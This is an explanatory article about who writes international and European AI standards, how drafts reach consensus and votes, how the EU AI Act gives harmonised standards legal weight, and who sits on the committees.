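# Who writes international AI safety standards, and how research becomes part of them

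## What is an AI standard, who writes it, and when does it bind anyone?

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements, guidance or test methods for repeated use. Standards specify paper sizes and screw threads, and an international committee has been writing them for artificial intelligence since 2018. Some AI standards define vocabulary or describe how to measure whether a neural network works reliably on distorted inputs. Others set requirements for how a company organises its work on AI. Almost all AI standards are voluntary when published.

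Standards matter for AI safety because AI laws rely on terms that nobody can test directly. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act gives no figure or test for "appropriate". Lawmakers left those details to standards committees, which therefore decide much of what the law will mean in practice.

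### Requirements, recommendations and reports

A company that claims to conform to a standard has to meet only the normative requirements in the text. In documents from ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards organisations, the word "shall" marks these requirements. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still claim conformity. The rest, such as examples, notes and many of the annexes, is informative, which means it explains the requirements without adding to them.

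The choice between "should" and "shall" can therefore decide whether a test happens. If the sentence reads "the provider should test the system against manipulated inputs", a provider that never runs the test still conforms. But even a "shall" can require little. "The provider shall document its approach to testing" obliges a company to have a document, whatever approach it describes. A requirement constrains a provider most when it comes with a threshold for passing and a test method, meaning a procedure whose result shows whether the product conforms. Many AI standards are instead management-system standards, which set out how an organisation must run a process, not how its product must perform. The best known of these for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.

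A full International Standard needs the widest agreement of any document type. A committee can publish a technical specification instead when the subject is still developing or a full standard lacks support. A technical specification may contain requirements, and the committee must review it within three years. A technical report contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with one, even if it advertises that it does.

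Subjects often move up from one type of document to another. One example is functional safety, the engineering discipline of making sure that a machine fails safely. According to meeting records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, its AI subcommittee approved a project on AI and functional safety in April 2020, and that project became a technical report. The subcommittee did not agree to hold a ballot on a second project, with the word "requirements" in the title, until April 2023.

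### The bodies and their members

Six bodies come up constantly in AI policy. They differ most in who can join.

| Body | What it is | Who its members are |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 ("SC 42") | The joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one per country, which send experts |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 ("JTC 21") | The joint AI committee of two European standards organisations | National bodies from 34 European countries, including every EU state |
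| ETSI | The European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology | Companies, universities and public authorities, which join directly |
| IEEE | A professional association of engineers with a standards arm | Individuals and, in some working groups, companies |
| ITU | The United Nations agency for telecommunications | Governments, with companies and universities in a lesser class of membership |
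| NIST | An agency of the US Department of Commerce | None: its staff write the documents and invite public comment |

National standards bodies represent their countries in ISO and, in Europe, in CEN. Most are private associations. Britain's is BSI, Germany's is DIN, and the American one is ANSI, which, according to ISO, also runs SC 42's secretariat. Despite its name, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is not the American member. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is government guidance that no committee of national bodies voted on.

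ETSI, IEEE, ITU, the European Commission and the World Trade Organization all have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them read and comment on drafts but not vote.

SC 42 and JTC 21 work on many of the same topics. The Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN concluded in 1991, is meant to keep them from duplicating each other's work, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. Under the Vienna Agreement, one side can lead the drafting of a text that both then vote on, or the European side can adopt a finished international standard in full. SC 42 assigned representatives to JTC 21 in October 2021, a few months after JTC 21 began, and a year later it set up a group to look for projects that the two could develop together.

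For standards that support the AI Act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows JTC 21 to build on ISO and IEC texts only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. Differing definitions of "risk" make this condition hard to meet. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and neglect the second. The Commission gives a mismatch of goals and definitions as its reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001 and for ordering a new European standard on quality management.

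### How a voluntary document gains force

Trade law is the least visible way for a standard to gain legal force. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their mandatory product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rules' aim. A national rule that follows an international standard for a legitimate purpose is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

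In 2002, in a case brought by Peru, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the European Union should have used a voluntary international food standard as a basis for one of its regulations. The regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, which shut out a related fish from Peru. The standard allowed the name for other species if the label added a qualifier.

The Agreement does not list the bodies whose documents count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. In 2012 the Appellate Body relied on the openness principle in a dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, which showed that the principles were more than soft guidance. It held that the labelling scheme was not an international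 standard in the Agreement's sense, because the scheme came from a separate agreement that countries could join only by invitation. SC 42 should pass that test easily because it is open to every country's national body, but a group of AI companies that published its own safety rules probably would not.

How far this applies to AI is less certain, because the Agreement covers goods and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services has a weaker rule, under which a panel need only take account of the international standards that a country applies.

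Buyers can also make a standard binding. The WTO's procurement agreement steers the governments that signed it towards international standards when they write purchasing specifications, and US federal policy has directed agencies since the 1990s to prefer voluntary consensus standards over government-written ones. Private buyers can do the same through contracts. If a bank requires its AI suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that standard becomes compulsory for any company that wants to supply the bank with AI.

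A law can then refer to a standard or reward those who follow it. A 2025 Texas AI law offers a defence to companies that discover their own violation and substantially follow NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Neither law makes a particular test compulsory. Even where no statute mentions a standard, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider the relevant standard's recommendations.

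### From request to presumption under the EU AI Act

The closest link between voluntary standards and binding law is in the EU. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated essential requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act follows this pattern, and one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has now completed the whole process of becoming a harmonised standard.

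The process starts with a request from the Commission. It sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, with a deadline of April 2025. The two organisations may decline such a request, but they accepted. By September 2024 they were reporting significant delays. On 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which the organisations also missed.

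The European Commission's second request covers ten areas: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice. This need not include research still at an experimental stage. Each standard must have an Annex Z that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists what the standard does not cover.

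JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not write the text. When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where the national bodies collect comments and vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, reached that stage in October 2025. In Germany, a national committee follows the JTC 21 working group responsible for the draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed the German edition for sale from 149.80 euros.

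The price is contentious because people ordinarily expect to read the law for free. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its second request that the AI standards may be subject to requests for access.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it at the end of July as the first standard supporting the AI Act. National bodies have to adopt a European standard as their own, but EN 18286 still had no special standing under the Act. The Commission first had to assess whether the standard matched the Act's requirements. It then published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 14 October 2026.

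That citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. Providers can meet the law in some other way, but then they have to show that their way is good enough.

Manufacturers of some products have a further incentive to apply standards. Under certain EU product laws, a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards can assess its own product without an outside body. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or technical rules adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. A manufacturer that uses its own methods instead has to pay for an outside assessment. I would hesitate to call such standards "voluntary" without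 qualification.

EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so its citation settles little about how an AI system must behave. It corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's quality management. The requirements on the system itself, including accuracy and robustness, are in Articles 9 to 15, and no cited standard covers those yet. The legal texts also differ on whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, while the 2026 amendment to the Act refers to a presumption for a wider group of provisions that includes Article 17.

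### Where the timetable stands

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed them. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Its preamble gives the late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

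Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set final dates in case that confirmation never came, and these are the two dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional part.

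The difference changes committee members' incentives. Under the Commission's plan, a slow committee would have delayed the law itself, though not past the final dates, so a participant who disliked the law would have had a reason to be slow. With fixed dates, the duties take effect whether or not the standards are ready, and delay mainly hurts the companies that were counting on the presumption. But legislators have already moved the dates once because standards were late, and participants may reasonably wonder whether they would do it again.

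The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far, with the rest still in development. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so any standards unfinished by then will need an extension or a new request. The Omnibus now also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together.

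None of this covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act allows for harmonised standards for them too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to European Parliament Research. Developers can instead rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their obligations, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

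## How does a draft become a standard, and what counts as consensus?

Every International Standard goes through the same stages. A small group of experts writes the first text, the committee's chair decides when the members agree on it, and national standards bodies vote at the end. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure, and its latest edition is the first to give the two organisations a single rulebook. Committees, including SC 42, have to follow this edition from 5 October 2026, according to a circular ISO sent to its members (ISO, 2026).

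### The stages of an International Standard

A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer (O-member), which can attend and comment. P-members decide which projects start. Every national body can vote on the later drafts, including those that never joined the committee, but a draft passes only if the P-members, counted separately, also approve it.

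| Stage | Text | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members, in a ballot of 12 weeks (or 8) | Two-thirds of the votes, and five P-members in favour that commit experts (four in small committees) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft, open to comment for 8 to 16 weeks | The committee's chair | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
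| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, in a 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies, in a six-week vote | The same two tests |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC's central offices | Correction of errors only |

Abstentions do not count in any ballot. A vote against a proposal or draft does not count either if the national body gives no reasons for it. A committee of 40 P-members could therefore start a project with 12 votes in favour, six against and 22 abstentions.

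A company that wants a new standard has to persuade a national body, the committee's secretariat or one of a few other eligible bodies to propose it. Once the project starts, P-members appoint experts to the working group, but those experts act in a personal capacity and need not follow their country's position.

National bodies then comment on the committee draft. The committee must record how it dealt with each comment, but it doesn't have to accept any of them. If two or more P-members disagree with the secretariat's plan to move to the next stage, the draft goes to a meeting. Under the new rules, the chair can skip the committee draft stage without a committee decision.

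Enquiry is the last good opportunity to change the text. A national body that wants a change must either vote no and give technical reasons, or vote yes and hope that its comments persuade the committee. It cannot make a yes vote conditional on the change. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, national bodies vote again, usually on a final draft. Nobody can alter the substance of that final draft, and ISO and IEC keep any comments on it for the standard's next review.

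The process takes time even when nobody disagrees. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ISO registered a draft on event logging in AI systems on 17 September 2025, but needed two months to translate it before the three-month ballot could open. The Directives now give a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year. ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that misses this deadline.

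Committees can publish some other documents with less agreement. A technical specification needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. A Publicly Available Specification, which is meant for urgent market needs, requires only a simple majority of them and can contain requirements. Neither has to go to an enquiry among all national bodies.

When several committees write a standard together, only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test. ISO's technical management board decided this in 2026, according to a summary by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). SC 42 has joint groups with other committees for testing AI systems and for functional safety.

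### Who decides that opposition is "sustained"?

The Directives take their definition of consensus from an older ISO/IEC guide. Consensus means general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. The process must also seek to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it need not end in unanimity.

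Several of those words call for judgement, which the Directives leave to the committee's leadership, chiefly the chair. Suppose that experts from consumer organisations repeatedly object to a test requirement that has no threshold for passing. The leadership first decides, case by case, whether they are an "important part" of the interests concerned. If not, it records the objection and the work continues. If they are, it has to try in good faith to resolve the objection. It does not have to succeed, and can still record the objection and move on if a solution would undo the agreement reached on the rest of the document.

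An objection counts as sustained only if someone raises it at a meeting where minutes are taken and a large enough group maintains it. Experts who object only by email therefore weaken their case. If it is unclear whether a revised committee draft has consensus, the leadership can accept a two-thirds vote of the participating members (P-members). Objectors can appeal but cannot veto the draft.

The chair has no vote and cannot represent a country on the committee. The national body that runs the secretariat nominates the chair, and two-thirds of the P-members voting in the parent committee must approve the choice. ANSI, the American member, nominates SC 42's chair. This makes the choice of chair more important than it looks from outside, though it isn't evidence of bias.

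Once an enquiry or approval ballot opens, the idea of sustained opposition no longer applies. From then on only the number of votes matters.

### Two votes on Microsoft's document format

The best-known fight over those numbers concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind Microsoft Word's .docx files. Governments had begun to ask for documents in open, standard formats, and a rival format, OpenDocument, had become an International Standard in 2006. Microsoft took its own format to Ecma International, an industry association, which approved it and submitted it to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. Ecma used a fast-track procedure for finished outside standards, so OOXML, at more than 6,000 pages, skipped the drafting stages and went directly to a five-month ballot with the same two tests as today.

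| Ballot | P-members, yes–no | Yes share (at least 66.7% needed) | All national bodies, yes–no | No share (at most 25% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17–15 | 17/32 = 53.1% | 51–18 | 18/69 = 26.1% |
| March 2008 | 24–8 | 24/32 = 75.0% | 61–10 | 10/71 = 14.1% |

In 2007 the draft failed both tests. It got 17 of the 32 P-member votes and needed 22. It would have passed the second test if one country had abstained instead of voting no, because no votes would then have been 17 of 68, exactly the 25% allowed.

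Critics at the time counted eleven countries that had moved up from observer to P-member before the ballot closed, including Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan. Nine of the eleven voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without them, the yes share among P-members would have been 8 out of 22, or 36%. Their votes raised that share a great deal, but not enough for the draft to pass.

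Voting problems also arose inside national bodies. Sweden's standards institute threw out its committee's vote in favour because one participant had voted more than once. Microsoft also admitted that an employee had offered business partners marketing support if they joined the Swedish committee and voted yes. Sweden eventually cast no valid vote for or against.

National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma answered with 1,027 proposed responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to review the responses. They ran out of time and settled most of them in a written vote without individual discussion. National bodies then had 30 days to change their original votes.

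Britain, Japan, South Korea and several other P-members switched from no to yes, and the draft passed. Without the eleven newcomers, the yes share in this second count would have been 16 out of 22, or 73%, which was still enough. So the outcome was probably decided by long-standing members who changed their votes, rather than by the suspicious-looking upgrades. Not all of those members had support at home. Norway's standards body switched to yes over the objections of most of its technical committee, whose chairman protested to ISO. More than half of that committee later resigned.

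Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, largely over how the Geneva meeting had handled the comments. The heads of ISO and IEC advised against taking the appeals further. Each appeal needed support from two-thirds of the members of the organisations' technical boards to continue. None of the four received it, so no conciliation panel heard the complaints. ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

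A wave of upgrades just before a vote could happen again without breaking any rule, because a national body can still change its status in any committee at any time. But a P-member that later misses an important ballot and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks becomes an observer. It can become a P-member again after a year. ISO and IEC have replaced the fast track with a new adoption process meant for outside documents that fill a recognised gap in a committee's programme.

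### Consensus in the IEEE and the IETF

Individuals or companies, rather than countries, vote on IEEE standards. They form a balloting group before the vote opens, so supporters cannot join partway through. Each member declares an interest category, such as producer or user, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the members must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The drafters must answer the comments behind each no vote, and the group then sees any unresolved objections and can reconsider its votes.

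This deals with two of the weaknesses in the OOXML ballots, the late arrivals and the votes with many abstentions. But it depends on people classifying themselves honestly. A consultant whose largest client is a producer might not register as one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no members and tries to avoid votes. The computer scientist David Clark gave it its motto, "rough consensus and running code", in 1992. A working group's chair listens to the arguments, sometimes asks the people in the room to hum for or against, and decides whether the group has dealt with every serious objection. Under IETF guidance from 2014, five people in favour and a hundred against could in principle still be rough consensus, if the group had answered all the technical objections the hundred raised. One person with a sound objection could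 also hold up everyone else.

This makes it pointless to fill the room with supporters, but it relies even more on the chair's judgment than ISO's rules do. The second half of the motto helps, because people can settle some arguments with code. For a specification to reach the IETF's highest level, at least two independent implementations must work together. The first level usually requires none, and many widely used internet standards never move beyond it.

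A test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system has no exact equivalent of running code, because two laboratories could get the same result from a test that measures the wrong thing. Agreement between laboratories is still worth having. The ISO/IEC Directives let a committee pause a project's 36-month time limit while laboratories compare their results, so the deadline is a weak excuse for skipping the comparison.

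### Europe's weighted vote

CEN and CENELEC use the same definition of consensus as ISO and IEC, and the technical committee's chair again judges whether the members have reached it, but large countries count for more in the votes. *Internal Regulations, Part 2* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) gives the current thresholds. In CEN, at least 55% of the votes must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes, with each country's weight fixed on a scale from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Abstentions do not count in either organisation.

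If the Commission has requested the standard, the votes are counted twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). A draft passes if it wins the EEA count, even if it loses the full count. If it wins only the full count, it is "pending". Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the committee and then the technical board look for a solution, and if they cannot agree, the 29 decide by weighted vote. Britain and Türkiye, which have about a quarter of the population in the full count, can force a discussion of an AI Act standard but cannot decide the result.

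JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft of EN 18286 to CEN's members for enquiry, so CEN's thresholds probably apply. If all 29 EEA members vote, Germany and France together have 33.3% of the population, just short of what they need to block a draft. With Austria they have 35.3%, so the draft fails the population count even if the other 26 countries support it.

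A European draft normally faces two votes, one at the 12-week public enquiry and an eight-week formal vote on the final text. The technical committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and it has accepted no technical changes, so national bodies have to plan for the enquiry being the only vote. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, CEN's guide to voting practice, advises them to vote yes at enquiry only if the draft would be acceptable without any of the requested changes. A body that votes yes at enquiry is expected to vote yes at the formal vote too, unless the text has changed substantially or has failed its assessment against EU law.

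### The October 2025 measures

In a September 2025 presentation to national officials, JTC 21's secretariat said its standards were late because they were complex and the first of their kind, because consensus took time, and because many of the experts had never drafted a standard before (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The committee had already cut administrative delays and brought in more resources.

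The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all of their committees, then stepped in. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through enquiry. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October they went further. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

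The October decision mainly changes what happens to comments, since the ordinary rules already allowed committees to skip the formal vote in some cases. Normally, if the committee accepts a technical correction at enquiry, the corrected text goes to a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 would instead publish the draft and deal with the comments in the next version. A national body that likes a draft overall but finds a serious error in one test could vote no and delay the whole standard, or vote yes and let companies follow the faulty test until a revision appears.

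Leaders of several of the AI standards projects wrote to the two organisations asking them to bring back the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and went against the core principles of standardisation. The accelerated drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), which also reports that critics among the drafters thought the plan could seriously harm standardisation.

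The boards replied that the measures were exceptional and meant to get the standards out on time, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported the same day. In their own statement, CEN and CENELEC also called the measures temporary. They said that they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, that each draft would return to its working group "for information and final comments", and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone.

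It is less clear than either side suggested whether the October plan broke the rules. Under the Internal Regulations, the technical committee's chair judges whether there is consensus before enquiry, and the boards kept that step. But CEN's voting guide describes an earlier check, in which the working group's convenor confirms, with the group's agreement, that there is consensus before the draft moves on. The plan let the working group comment on a draft but did not require the group to agree to it. That removes a check that matters most to people whose national body does not share their view, because they have no vote later.

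ETUC reported in November that JTC 21's chair had worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

### Which shortcuts were used?

EN 18286, the quality management standard, seems to have used neither of the October shortcuts. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, so it did not need a small drafting group. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the standard records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. The Digital Policy Alert database gives an adoption date of 12 July, which probably refers to a later administrative step.

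The text also changed between the two votes. The October draft covered organisations that provide AI systems. The catalogue's later version adds that the standard is primarily for those placing high-risk systems on the market or putting them into service. Such a change would normally require a formal vote, so JTC 21 appears to have dealt with at least some of the enquiry comments before publication.

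It is less clear what happened to the six delayed drafts. The small group may well have worked on them, but none had become a harmonised standard by October 2026. The project leaders' worst fear was that standards would be published with known faults because nobody had time to correct them. That had not happened by then, but the boards' hope of having the whole set ready by the end of the year looked unrealistic.

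Pressure for speed has continued beyond JTC 21. The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) that the Commission proposed changes to the EU's standard-setting rules in October 2026, meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal includes clearer deadlines and would let companies use interim documents to support a claim of conformity. This would help companies waiting for an AI standard, but it could also give legal weight to texts that have not yet been through the final vote.

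In the summer of 2025, before the boards took their decision, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the AI standards. On 27 November 2026, she called on the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

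## Who sits on the AI committees?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, and ISO and IEC do not publish one for SC 42. Outsiders have had to work out the membership from online profiles, a survey and a few national lists. These sources differ on whether industry is in the majority.

### Two counts of JTC 21

The most detailed count is in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group critical of corporate lobbying. Its researchers identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and adding people described as members in others' posts, plus a few found through conference pages and similar material.

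| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not broken down | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. The 29 people in the last row fall outside the published categories and may include staff of public authorities and standards bodies.

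More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, about 13 people, which is as many as came from civil society. The article's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", suggests a larger share for American technology companies. Among the American companies, Microsoft and IBM had four experts each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei also had four, and most of the European companies had only one.

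The consultants are harder to classify because they do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. A consultant might be working for a multinational or a ten-person start-up.

The search could have skewed the result in either direction. Consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work, which would inflate industry's share. Large companies might tell their staff to be discreet, which would lower that share. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of experts were more likely than others to list themselves, which seems too confident. It also could not confirm every membership, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

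In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said that the register of members had more than 200 names, so the search had missed more than a quarter of them. They also conceded that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but they had no official figures and were answering a question that quoted the campaign group's percentages.

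The European Commission gave a different account in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched on 14 March 2025. The questionnaire covered the working-group experts' nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. Its results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login. The Commission gave no exact figures or response rate, and it did not define "independent".

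The membership probably changed little in the two months between the article and the questionnaire, but both counts could still be right.

Different response rates alone could explain the difference. Suppose that 110 of 200 experts come from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second answer, there will be 44 replies from industry and 54 from the others, and industry will appear to be in the minority. Trade union and consumer representatives lead the task group that ran the survey, so their contacts may well have been more willing to answer.

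The categories could matter even more. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample did that, consultants, academics and civil society would make up 60 of the 143 people. For a bare majority of 72, another 12 public officials or independents would have to be among the 29 people in the last row. That is plausible, and it would not require anyone to have joined or left.

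Neither count shows who does the work. More than 100 people attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in February 2024, in person or online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but far fewer write the text. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. Counting only active members wouldn't necessarily raise industry's share, because the same article describes the few civil society experts as very active in the working groups.

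Settling the question would require CEN and CENELEC to publish figures on who employs the experts and who pays for their time, including consultants' clients, and to break down attendance and written comments in the same way. They could do this without naming anyone. The minutes already list the participants at each meeting, but the register records only the national body that appointed each expert, so someone would still have to ask about employers and clients.

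### The national committees behind the votes

Each national body that votes on the drafts forms a single position in a "mirror committee" of interested parties at home, then presents that position abroad. A report for a European Commission forum calls this the national delegation principle. A few national bodies publish the names of their mirror committee's members, and these lists are stronger evidence of membership than LinkedIn profiles.

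Corporate Europe Observatory examined the membership of three national AI committees and found that industry held more than half of the places in each. In Britain, two of the 89 members came from civil society and about one in five from universities. In France, 4% of members came from civil society and 18% were academics and researchers. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

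Three countries cannot represent all 34 in CEN and CENELEC, and the bodies that publish their lists may differ from those that don't. Still, the lists suggest that the questionnaire's result, even if correct, is weak evidence of who decides the votes. Experts from outside industry could outnumber company staff in a JTC 21 working group but be outnumbered by them in the national committees that decide how to vote on its draft.

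Company employees also hold some of the leading posts. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but usually has more time for the committee's work and more influence in its discussions than other members.

### What is known about SC 42

Roughly forty countries are participating members of SC 42, and others observe. Country totals reveal little about who the experts work for. In January 2025, for example, the committee's chair was a vice-president of the research and development arm of Huawei, a Chinese company, although the American member, ANSI, nominates the chair.

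At that time, the convenors, who judge whether a working group has reached consensus, included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Companies also supplied many of the editors, who prepare the text. JTC 21's public overview of its projects named an editor for each of seven ISO and IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented companies.

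The data on ordinary experts are much poorer. The latest study of ISO participants by type of employer that Corporate Europe Observatory could cite dates from 2004, more than a decade before SC 42 existed, and covers ISO standards in general. Industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who work in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that SC 42 is almost exclusively Big Tech. They may be right, but no published count confirms it, and the 2004 share of industry and consultants was slightly lower than the 55% that the group found in JTC 21.

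There is better evidence that civil society has trouble getting access to the committees and their meetings. The EU-funded stakeholder organisations have a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC committees but no automatic right at ISO. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to the civil society newsletter that ETUC helps produce could attend in person, so they had to rely on the meeting documents for their report.

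### What it costs to take part

A university researcher who wants to work on an AI Act standard normally has to start with a national body. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that newcomers first pay the national body a membership fee and can then ask to join the delegation. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

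Small firms, societal groups and academics who want to take part in national standardisation may find no office or contact person to help them. In a survey for the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 governments that answered had neither.

The fee is often the smallest burden on experts. They typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and JTC 21 held plenary meetings in Dublin, Bath, Turin and Copenhagen between February 2024 and November 2025. The committees do not pay them for their time. A project can take three years or more, and someone who attends only the occasional meeting will miss most of the drafting. The workload became heavy enough that in March 2025 the committee issued advice on coping with stress, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

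A company that sells AI in Europe can treat all this as a business expense, because it will have to comply with the resulting standard anyway, but a trade union or charity gets no such return. ETUC made this point to committee officers in its part of CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), calling standardisation's business model "pay to play". Before it joins a committee, ETUC asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether it has someone with the right expertise, and whether it can afford to stay for several years. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards of every kind, from face masks to wind turbines, and about 14 to 17 experts who sit on technical committees.

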